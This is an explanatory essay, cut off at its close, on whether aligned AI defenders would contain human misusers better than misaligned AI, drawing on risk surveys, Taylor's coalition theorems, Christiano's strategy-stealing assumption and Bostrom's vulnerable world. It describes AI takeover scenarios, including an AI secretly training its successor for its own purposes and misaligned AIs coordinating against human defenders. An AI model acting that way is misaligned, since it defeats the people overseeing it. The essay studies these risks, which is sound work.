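# The argument that human misusers of AI, unlike misaligned AI, would face equally capable aligned defenders

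## The claim, its terms, and how published estimates divide AI risk

Researchers who work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually separate the risk that AI systems take power for themselves from the risk that people use AI to take power or do enormous harm. Many who estimate these risks give more weight to the first. One reason is the defender argument, which holds that human misusers of AI, unlike misaligned AI, would face equally capable aligned defenders.

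The argument is that a person or group trying to seize power with AI would face states and companies whose own AI is about as capable and follows their instructions. A misaligned AI might not face such opposition, because the defenders' own AI systems could be misaligned too.

The argument is that people will misuse AI, perhaps often and with terrible results, but are less likely than a misaligned AI to end up in control. The argument is based on what alignment theorists call the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that humans with similar resources and aligned AI could do anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence.

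### The terms

Misuse means people deliberately using an obedient AI to cause serious harm or seize power. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two by which actor has the bad intent, since measures against bad humans differ greatly from measures against bad AI. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) says that the people involved in misuse wanted the bad outcome, whereas in misalignment the AI wanted it and its makers did not.

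Misuse would include a terrorist group using a model to help design a pathogen, or a president using AI-run police and drones to cancel an election. An example of misalignment would be an AI that a company has put in charge of its research, and that secretly trains its successor to serve the AI's own purposes instead of the company's.

Grace doubts that this sorting helps much with realistic cases. She thinks a likely route to a bad outcome is AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not own or do not care about. This could happen without anyone wanting a disaster. The defender argument still has to separate misuse from misalignment because it compares them.

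In this argument, an "aligned" AI is one that reliably does what its operator intends, whether or not the operator is good. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, under which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The terrorists' AI and the president's AI are both aligned by that standard. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for an aligned AI serving a bad operator, a principal being whoever an agent acts for. The remedies it lists are to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters and to prevent them from removing the safeguards in existing models.

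Commercial chatbots complicate this, because their makers train them to refuse some requests. A model that refuses to help a would-be poisoner does what its developer wants but not what its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung address this with the term "alignment target", the group whose goals the system's goals are supposed to match. If the group included everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no conceptual link between alignment and misuse, because nobody would be outside the group for the AI to harm. But anyone who can retrain a model can change its target, often cheaply, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters.

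Defenders are the states, companies and other organisations that would use their AI to stop an attempted catastrophe or takeover. The term describes a role and doesn't imply approval, so an authoritarian state's security service counts as a defender while it hunts for a group building a bioweapon.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else and to keep that lead. Gaining one is much harder than causing great damage. A group that released an engineered virus might kill millions of people and still control nothing afterwards, with every surviving government looking for it. The defender argument is most plausible as a claim about decisive advantage, and it needs further premises to support any conclusion about how much harm a misuser could do before being defeated.

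### Two kinds of misuser

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that the term "misuse" covers two threats with little in common. In the first, weak actors gain offence-dominant capabilities, meaning those for which stopping an attack takes far more resources than making one. The standard example is terrorists using AI to design bioweapons they currently lack the skill to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo seriously tried and failed to make such weapons without AI. In the second, people who are already powerful gain an advantage over everyone else that may be unassailable. A head of government might stage a coup from within and make the new regime permanent, or the chief executive of an AI company might use its best model to become a dictator.

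The two threats also need different remedies. A developer may stop a customer by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by removing hazardous knowledge from its training data. Neither step does much against an executive or official with the authority to use a version without those restraints. Shlegeris complains that work on misuse by customers often gets credit for addressing misuse by executives and officials.

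Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divides the subject in the same way. In *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, he asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in a data centre around 2027, and then to advise a government on what to fear from this "country of geniuses". One worry is what the geniuses' own goals might be. Another is that they follow instructions like mercenaries, and terrorists get hold of some of them. A third is that a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it. The terrorists and the dictator differ partly in how many geniuses they control, since the terrorists have only a few and the dictator has all of them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, says more generally in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, that misuse and misalignment both look radically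 different depending on which actor is involved.

The defender argument fits weak misusers far better. The police, the army, software companies and AI developers all have more AI than a terrorist cell, and usually better AI, and the cell controls none of them. Even so, having AI as good as the attacker's may not be enough where attack takes far fewer resources than defence, a caveat already present in Shlegeris's wording.

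The argument assumes that attacker and defender are different people, which may not be true when the misuser is powerful. The AI that ought to resist a president's coup may obey the president, and if so, the better aligned it is, the more faithfully it will carry out the coup.

### How estimates divide the risk

The clearest numerical split comes from a survey that is now dated. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it, with a sixth option for any other cause.

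Three of the scenarios describe AI taking over. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Respondents gave this about 16 per cent on average. They also gave about 16 per cent to the second, in which training accidentally teaches many AIs to seek influence. They gave about 18 per cent to the third, in which AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people really care about, so humanity slowly loses its say over the future. The other two scenarios are war made worse by AI and intentional misuse, which together received 26 per cent in a common breakdown of the results. Other causes received 25 per cent.

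That 26 looks like what is left after subtracting the other answers from 100. Clarke and his colleagues themselves report that the mean for each of the five scenarios was between 15 and 18 per cent, which would put war and misuse together at 30 or more. The means need not add up to 100, because the researchers asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

By either measure, misuse drew about as much probability as any single takeover scenario. The three takeover scenarios together drew about half of the total, well ahead of misuse. Misuse might have received a larger share if the questionnaire had split it into two options, one for terrorists and one for dictators, since people tend to spread their probability over whatever options a form offers. An even split across the six options would give each about 17 per cent, which is close to the averages. Individual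 answers were much less even. Nearly nine in ten respondents gave two or more scenarios 10 per cent or less, and every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent.

The survey's wording was also loose. It counted as "due to AI" any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader objected that this included a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. The people who ran the survey replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so. The form also had no question about respondents' reasons, so a researcher who put misuse at 5 per cent may have had in mind well-armed defenders, the difficulty of alignment, or no definite reason.

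A more recent and much broader panel produced a different order. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own field. For each of these, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are, and if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

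| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack) | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Here deliberate attack by humans ranks first of the three and misalignment last, though the gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from about 15 to 27.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks also came first when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, followed by power centralisation.

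These figures do not refute the 2021 weighting, because they measure something else. Saeri and colleagues set the bar for catastrophe at, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. A severe enough cyberattack could pass the financial mark without bringing down any government. The short, five-year horizon also favours dangers that need no great advance in AI. The categories overlap, so the percentages are not shares of a total. The highest-scoring category, "dangerous capabilities" (21.5 per cent), mixes misuse, misalignment and accident. "Power centralisation" covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as anything like a seizure of power. The study does establish that a large group of specialists, asked about near-term harm, does not rank misaligned AI above human attackers.

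Some recent estimates divide AI risk in words rather than numbers. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts bad outcomes into catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power in a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He adds a "hot mess", in which many lesser failures combine and no single cause stands out. If the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, he guesses that the result will be a hot mess. He does not rule out an AI that schemes its way to power, but he thinks the way current models fail makes this less likely. He is particularly concerned about concentration of power.

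Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic, comes closer to the traditional weighting. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that a human takeover of the world is less likely than an AI takeover, but "maybe not by that much". He thought a human takeover would be just as bad and probably worse, because people can be vindictive. He also thought the AI safety community had been a little too focused on misalignment.

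### Who makes the argument

The defender argument is mostly left implicit, though it would be a natural reason to give for these estimates. Its premise and the weighting of risks it would support appear in different places.

Barak states the premise outright, treating attack and defence as a game. In the textbook version, both players know every available move and can calculate without limit. Those assumptions fail if one player is much more intelligent than the other, because the cleverer player can predict its opponent's strategy, apart from any random choices, and find moves that the opponent does not know exist. If intelligence grows with compute, the processing power on which AI runs, and good actors hold far more compute than bad actors and use it wisely, Barak concludes that many settings could shift in favour of defence. His argument therefore requires defenders to have a large advantage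 in compute, which is more than equality. He does not rank AI takeover above human takeover. He uses the point to argue that society should speed up its defences, and he admits that the balance is less clear to him in biology than in cybersecurity.

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky explains why misaligned AI is his main concern, but his reasons don't include the argument that human misusers would face defenders with equally capable AI. He thinks misaligned AI is likely by default unless people take specific steps against it, and hard to prevent. He also sees real hope of avoiding it, especially if more people come to understand the danger, and believes it gets too little attention compared with the simpler goal of having the right people build powerful AI first. Pursuing that goal could backfire by provoking rival governments, he argues, and it is hard to tell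 who the right people are. Several of these are reasons to work on misalignment rather than reasons to think it probable. A person could accept all of them and still believe that human misusers are more likely than misaligned AI to win.

He does reason about defenders when discussing cyberattacks. He told 80,000 Hours that AI that is good at hacking will also be good at defence, and that friendly hackers with early access to it could find and patch the holes first. Societies could also fall back on tedious precautions that they now skip, such as stricter authentication or taking more systems off the network. He then warned that most of this does not hold for bioweapons. When discussing human power grabs in the same interview, he offered no comparable reassurance. He feared that whoever has the most access to AI that automates research could very quickly become more powerful than everyone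 else.

*Do any of the AI risk evaluations focus on humans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a similar argument with a different conclusion. One participant asked whether a human with a weaker AI might wreck civilisation before any AI grew strong enough to do it unaided. A commenter replied that most people do not want to destroy civilisation, and that by the time one of the exceptions gets AI that could do it, somebody else will have stronger AI. The defender argument relies on other AI for protection, but this commenter expects the stronger AI to be the greater danger, since it could destroy civilisation "on its own".

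Other reasons for the same weighting do not involve defenders. One is that few people want a catastrophe. The same commenter counts about a hundred actors that have been able to destroy the world for decades, and says none has wanted to. Another reason is that, as Karnofsky remarks, a takeover by misaligned AI would make the remaining problems irrelevant.

The most substantial of them is that misuse on the largest scale requires AI that can be aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an operator cannot use an AI to set up a dictatorship if it does not follow the operator's goals. If alignment proves very hard, a would-be dictator will fail at it like everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still regard both misuse and misalignment as severe dangers, and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

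This reason is hard to reconcile with the defender argument, because defenders need obedient AI as much as misusers do. Progress in alignment helps both sides, and without enough of it defenders have no AI they can use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that alignment comes in degrees, and that partly aligned AI might still serve for a single catastrophic act. Defenders have to rely on their AI every day, so misusers may benefit more from partly reliable systems because they need to succeed only once.

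## The case that aligned defenders would contain human misusers

Because the defender argument is mostly left implicit, any full statement of it is a reconstruction. This version has five premises.

1. Defenders have AI that obeys them.
2. Their AI is at least as capable as the attackers' AI, counting both the quality of the systems and how many can run at once.
3. Defenders are willing and able to use their AI against an attack in time.
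4. The attackers do not form one coordinated population.
5. Attack is not much cheaper than defence.

Conclusion: human misusers who try to gain a decisive advantage with AI will probably fail.

The fifth premise, usually left unstated, is that equally capable defenders are strong enough to stop an attacker. This is true only where stopping an attack takes about as many resources as making one. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* concludes that the balance between offense and defense remains uncertain, so an existential threat could persist even if alignment were solved.

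### What happens when a premise is dropped

A hardware advantage does not help defenders if their AI does not obey them. It may even hurt them, since the systems running on that hardware could side with the attacker. The AI also has to keep obeying them over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its operator's at present, from dynamic alignment, in which they continue to match as the operator's goals change. Defenders need dynamic alignment because an attack forces them to change their plans, while a misuser with one fixed plan might need only static alignment.

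If the attackers' AI is better, the defenders may be unable to counter what it devises. The extreme case is a monopoly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite Friederich's warning that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned artificial general intelligence (AI superior to humans at virtually all cognitive work) may have far more power than any present technology provides. They also point out that stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, effectively puts the thief in the designer's position. But a thief who copies the defenders' best model only matches the quality of their AI, and would also need a great many chips to match its quantity.

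Capable AI helps defenders only if they use it. A government with access to the best model in the world could still lose its power grid to an attacker if the grid's operators had not yet installed the defences.

The argument compares each attacker with the defenders' combined strength, so it relies on the premise that attackers don't coordinate. The comparison seems fair for human misusers, because terrorists, criminal gangs and dictators want different things and often fight one another. If they did act together, the defenders would have to outmatch all of them at once.

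Finally, if attack is much cheaper than defence, the other four premises can all be true and the attacker can still win.

If AI is misaligned, the premises about obedience and coordination are the most doubtful. A training flaw shared by many systems could both deprive the defenders of their AI and give the attacker allies.

### Taylor's result on coalitions

The formal basis of the argument is a pair of theorems in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. A unit-sum game models competition for a fixed prize. Each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of the prize, where shares are never negative and add up to 1. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world, *X*, that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their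 actions jointly, possibly at random, and its policy is the probability with which it chooses each joint action.

The most relevant theorem concerns large majorities. Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Then, whatever policies the other players have adopted, the coalition has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* for every possible value of *X*. With *k* = 100, a coalition of 99 per cent of the players can expect at least 99 per cent of the prize.

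The proof treats the outsiders as one group and has the coalition imitate them. The coalition is large enough to form *k* − 1 teams of the same size as that group, perhaps with a few members left over. Each team chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the outsiders, independently of the other teams. Because the game is symmetric and the *k* groups have equal sizes and identical policies, they all have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the outsiders can expect at most 1/*k*, and the coalition gets the rest.

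Taylor's other theorem shows why minorities have no such guarantee. For any number of players, there are symmetric games in which any coalition of more than half the players can take almost everything. In her example, the players who choose the most popular of *k* actions divide the prize equally. If a majority agrees on a randomly chosen action, that action is certain to be the most popular, and an outsider has only a one in *k* chance of guessing it.

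The guarantee for large majorities covers expected shares, but the distribution of outcomes could vary. An attacker with an expected share of 1 per cent might get exactly 1 per cent every time, or might have a one in a hundred chance of taking the whole prize. A higher chance would push its expected share above 1 per cent, so the theorem, under its assumptions, limits the chance of total victory. The limit rises with the outsiders' combined size. If twenty groups each have 1 per cent of the players, the chance that one of them takes everything could be as high as 20 per cent.

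Those assumptions are hard to meet. The majority has to know the outsiders' policy to imitate it. Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances, such as where one is. A policy worth copying would therefore have to be a general method for choosing a plan to suit one's situation, and she does not think it obvious how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

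The majority in Taylor's proof never needs a joint plan, because its members coordinate only within teams the size of the opposing group. This makes secrecy a less serious problem for the defender argument. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition may be unable to keep a joint plan secret, but states and companies would not all have to act as one.

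The guarantee is also weaker for majorities that fall between the neat fractions. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition of nearly two thirds may be unable to get more than half of the prize, and linked to a game that a majority loses. In its simplest form, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. Two allies who choose different colours always profit at the expense of the other three. The three lose three dollars between them if they all choose the same colour, and 50 cents between them if they split two and one. They cannot fully copy the pair's strategy, because one of them is left without a partner. At 99 to 1 an unpaired member hardly matters, but defenders with a modest majority could not rely on getting their proportional share.

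### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's result to AI. In his example, humans with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups. If each group acquired influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry humans should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

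This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption because it requires each group of humans to do as well as an AI with the same resources. Christiano specifies that they must gain "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later. This matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used.

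The assumption is most plausible for money and other resources. An aligned AI can invest exactly as an unaligned one would, with the profits going to a different owner. Some strategies work only for groups of a certain size. Favouring people who share one's values, for example, helps most when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this from a minority but not the other way round. Other strategies may be impossible to copy, such as manoeuvres in a parliament whose obscure rules favour one set of values.

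*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains the danger and the remedy with an analogy from finance. An investor with 100 dollars mistakenly hands 50 to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year while the investor doubles his, the rival will eventually own almost everything. But if a fund with a million dollars loses 100,000 to a competitor, it can split the remainder into nine funds of 100,000 and run each the way the competitor runs its own. It should then keep about 90 per cent of the total. The remedy fails if the fund cannot work out what the competitor is doing or lacks the skilled staff to do the same.

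Christiano wrote that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers estimated the probability that he was right about this. Their median answer was 28 per cent, and only four answers were above 50. The sample was small and self-selected, and the poll did not collect reasons. Some readers may have doubted that anyone would solve alignment, which would be a much weaker reason for doubt when the opponent is a human misuser.

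Christiano also thought that a large human coalition would have better options than matching its opponents, such as simply stopping a minority from doing something bad. The defender argument depends on this claim. Police forces, for example, can contain a gang without growing at the same rate. The relative difficulty of attack and defence matters more when one side is trying to stop an opponent than when it is competing with one.

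### Ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures. They concern different premises of the defender argument, and some matter much less when the opponent is human.

He regards failure to align AI as the most important. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Defenders could then no longer be assumed to have AI that obeys them. His worry that institutions may escape human control and pursue their own agendas also undermines that assumption, though to a lesser degree, and he thinks institutions are currently much weaker than the people who make them up. In the comments on his post, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

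Defenders may not use their AI to the full, partly because people care about much besides long-run influence. Christiano says that if an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes all of them to gaining influence while humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with 10 per cent of the influence. People may also refuse to use ruthless methods. An attacker could manipulate the person an aligned AI serves, and the AI would then faithfully pursue the wrong aim. Simple ideologies may also be easier to spread by persuasion than complicated values, giving their supporters a method that others cannot copy.

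Christiano thinks that humans suffer a one-time loss from caring less about the long run, which the majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model with a less favourable result. In the model, aligned AIs give humans resources that a misaligned AI would keep for its own goal. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, one insufficiently aligned AI with resources is enough to drive the human share down to a baseline level or below. A population of aligned AIs is stable only if the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give away. The two views differ mainly over whether the loss recurs. Defenders keep most of what they had after a single loss, but their share keeps shrinking if they grow more slowly. In both views, a majority can protect itself if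 it penalises the minority.

Christiano lists coordination as a danger from opponents whose goals are easy to state. AIs with simple, explicit values might agree on a compromise and work together very efficiently, while humans fail to form 99 equally effective coalitions. He thinks humans have adequate solutions, such as dividing the proceeds fairly or holding lotteries for control of pooled resources. He also thinks a large group of people with shared explicit values is relatively unlikely to gain a major advantage in the same way.

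Three other failures arise when one side can tolerate more damage or risk than the other. Humans need food, clean air and functioning ecosystems, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten them with an engineered plague. A small group could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of it, and a majority that wants the world to survive could not credibly make the same threat. Reckless actors can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious ones must avoid. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, observed that Taylor's argument requires the contest to be zero-sum, with one side's gain always equal to the other's loss. Threats of destruction violate this, because carrying one out leaves less for everybody. He added that small groups can gain an advantage by leaving large groups to prevent extinction, since both benefit equally from preventing it.

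The remaining two items have little bearing on misuse. One is the gradual change of human values over generations. The other is the possibility that people's main influence comes through simulations of civilisations like theirs.

### Wei Dai's objection about human error

In the discussion beneath the post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's alignment proposals, argued that an obedient AI could be at a disadvantage against an equally intelligent unaligned one. Human users, he argued, make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist pursuing their true goals. An AI that respects its user's wishes will defer to those mistakes, and unaligned AIs will exploit them. For example, users may not understand a complex or subtle strategy, in which case their AI cannot steal it. He concluded that Christiano should not treat successful strategy-stealing as a default without explaining how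 the AI could remain under human control and still compete.

Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its moves, rather than watching its opponent and copying them. The user would leave the details to the AI, asking it for something like making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to "start a car company."

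Dai was not satisfied, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player can see that the opponent is gaining a better position, but can do nothing about it unless he hands every decision to an AI of his own that plays directly to win.

Christiano's reply seems right, since a user who delegates broadly need not understand every step. But broad delegation makes the defenders more dependent on their AI's obedience, because they will have fewer chances to notice if it goes wrong. Defenders who insist on approving each step will be slower and will sometimes overrule good advice, so their AI will be less effective than its raw ability suggests and may not match an equally capable AI used by misusers.

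### Why the result applies to human misusers

Taylor's theorem does not depend on what the players want or what they are made of, so a terrorist group with 1 per cent of the world's AI is in the same formal position as an unaligned AI with 1 per cent. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explicitly applies this reasoning to human misusers. If aligned AI is about as competitive as unaligned AI, some people will still do bad things with it, but they should not be able to outcompete everyone else by much, and their influence should stay limited.

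The assumptions fit human misusers better than unaligned AI in several ways. Misusers need a method for making AI obey, and defenders can probably use the same one. Because misusers are human, they need to eat and breathe, other people can deceive them, and they may spend the proceeds on themselves. Their AI will also respect their mistakes, so the problem Dai raises affects both sides.

It is also more natural to assume that defenders start with most of the world's resources when the threat is human misusers rather than misaligned AI. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Christiano's post in its comments, accepted that humans who had solved alignment, controlled 99 per cent of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep at least that share, but he was puzzled about how the world would reach that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which people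 fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and in those he expected the AI to get most of the resources. He could imagine the 99 to 1 split if people had mostly solved alignment but some unaligned AI still appeared, either by accident or because malicious actors built it. The split needs no such explanation when the misusers are small groups of humans such as terrorists, who already control only a tiny fraction of the world's resources.

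Some of the failures could also occur when the opponent is a human misuser rather than a misaligned AI. Dai noted that a few people want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and might build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. They could use methods that rule out any later benefit to themselves, though killing everyone would not give them a decisive advantage in the sense of lasting control. A would-be ruler who wants a world left to govern has more reason to avoid such methods, but could still threaten to use them.

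The result gives no reason to expect that defenders would contain misusers who start with most of the resources. If a government or company controls 99 per cent of the world's AI and intends to misuse it, Taylor's theorem implies that the misuser has the advantage.

### Karnofsky's deployment argument

Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) describes how some people's AI could hold off other people's. He calls the question of what to do with powerful AI, once someone is close to building it, the deployment problem. Moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly could let someone less careful get there first. He divides companies, governments and other developers into the cautious, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and the incautious. He hopes the cautious will always have enough collective power to contain the incautious, either by stopping them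 from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe.

To contain misusers, cautious developers probably need powerful AI of their own. If they all abstained from building it, incautious developers would end up with the stronger systems. Once cautious developers are confident that an AI is safe, they should deploy it quickly. Safe AI could patch security holes, compete with dangerous AI for money and allies, and help governments detect and interfere with dangerous projects.

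Karnofsky is concerned with careless developers whose AI has gone wrong, but most of these measures would also work against people whose AI does exactly what they ask. A patched server keeps out both a rogue AI and a criminal using an obedient one. He also emphasises protecting model weights, since stealing them could mean stealing the AI itself. He warns that good enough security may be far beyond what a company would normally pay for.

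He is less reassuring about whether defenders will do all this. Commercial incentives would not produce many of these measures, and some would be unprecedented. Even if making powerful AI safe took only about 10 per cent more effort than making it dangerous, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because so many developers might skip the extra effort. Caution also delays defenders, because a responsible developer has to establish that its AI is safe before using it for defence, while an attacker who does not mind the risk can start at once.

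### An illustration with numbers

The following arithmetic is the author's own illustration and does not come from any published model. Suppose attackers hold a share *s* of the world's AI capability, with quality and quantity combined into one figure. Defenders hold the rest, 1 − *s*, and use a fraction *w* of it against the attack. Each unit of attack takes *r* units of defence to stop. The attack succeeds when

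*s* × *r* > (1 − *s*) × *w*.

An *r* of 1 means attack and defence require equal resources, and a higher *r* favours the attacker. The last column below gives the value *r* must exceed for the attack to succeed.

| Case | Attackers' share (*s*) | Fraction defenders use (*w*) | Attack succeeds if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small group, full defence | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| One small group, weak defence | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
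| Twenty such groups united, weak defence | 20% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversary is most of all deployed AI, full defence | 90% | 1 | about 0.11 |

In this model, a small group facing a full defence can succeed only if defence takes about a hundred times the resources that attack does. If the defenders use only a tenth of their AI, a ratio of ten is enough. Slow defenders help the attacker in the same way as easier attacks, since cutting the share of AI that defenders use (*w*) to a tenth has exactly the same effect as multiplying the resource ratio (*r*) by ten.

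Uniting twenty groups has a larger effect. They would win even if attack and defence took equal resources, and the defenders could stop them only if defence took at most 40 per cent of the resources that attack did. If the same groups attacked one at a time, and the defenders could turn the same 8 per cent of the world's AI on each in turn, *r* would have to exceed 8 for the groups to win. The groups would not need a formal alliance, because twenty that happened to attack at the same moment would stretch the defenders just as thinly.

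The model is crude because it ignores surprise, treats all AI capability as interchangeable, and assigns one value of *r* to every kind of attack, although the resources needed to stop a computer virus may be unrelated to those needed to stop a biological one. It also defines success as an attack getting through, which may not give the attacker a decisive advantage.

The last row shows the kind of case that people most worried about misaligned AI have in mind. If nine tenths of deployed AI were misaligned and acted together, the remaining tenth could stop it only if attack took at least nine times as many resources as defence, even with all the aligned systems in use.

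## The view that equal capability does not protect when attack is cheaper than defence

Giving attackers and defenders equally capable AI does not give them equal chances, because defenders have more to do. The people protecting an electricity network have to secure every substation, supplier and password, while someone trying to break in needs only one that the defenders missed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about cybersecurity and adds that many organisations struggle with even basic precautions. AI may also let attackers finish in minutes instead of weeks, before any human defender has responded.

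An offence-dominant field is one with a high value of *r* in the earlier arithmetic. The related term "offence-defence balance" has several meanings, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some, including the extent of the damage, vulnerability to coercion, and the difficulty or efficiency of attacking. The choice of meaning affects the defender argument because a weapon can make it very easy to cause damage without making conquest any easier.

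### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates extreme offence-dominance with an alternative history. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and other scientists would have found the method eventually. Governments could have banned glass and seized batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and curious people would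 have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

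Whether a technology lets small groups bring down civilisation depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom considers a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they can make only one bulky nuclear bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they can make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one such team has to succeed. A weapon that destroys just one city could also be enough if almost anyone could make it, since hundreds of people might each use one. If one person in a million were willing, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 such people.

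Giving everyone better tools may not help, because the apocalyptic residual gets them too. AI that made every biologist ten times as productive would do the same for the few who wanted to start a plague. The majority could use its tools to protect itself only if some workable protection existed, and Bostrom suggests that there may be none against nuclear weapons. Defenders with a thousand times as much AI as the attackers could still be unable to save a city after a bomb had gone off. Without a workable protection, the world would stay vulnerable for as long as people knew how to make the weapon.

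Defenders might, however, catch the bomb-maker beforehand. Bostrom thinks that surviving such inventions in general would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Capable AI could do much of the watching, so the defenders' advantage in AI might still matter, though for policing rather than protection. But whoever ran the surveillance could misuse it. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers defences that protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep", to those that hunt down attackers.

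Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis weakens the defender argument even if it is only possibly true, because that argument requires an affordable defence in every field where a single attack could be decisive.

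### Byrnes's reasons for doubting good AI as a defence

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that good AI systems, even powerful ones, would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. He is writing about misaligned AI, so we need to check whether each of his reasons also applies to human misusers.

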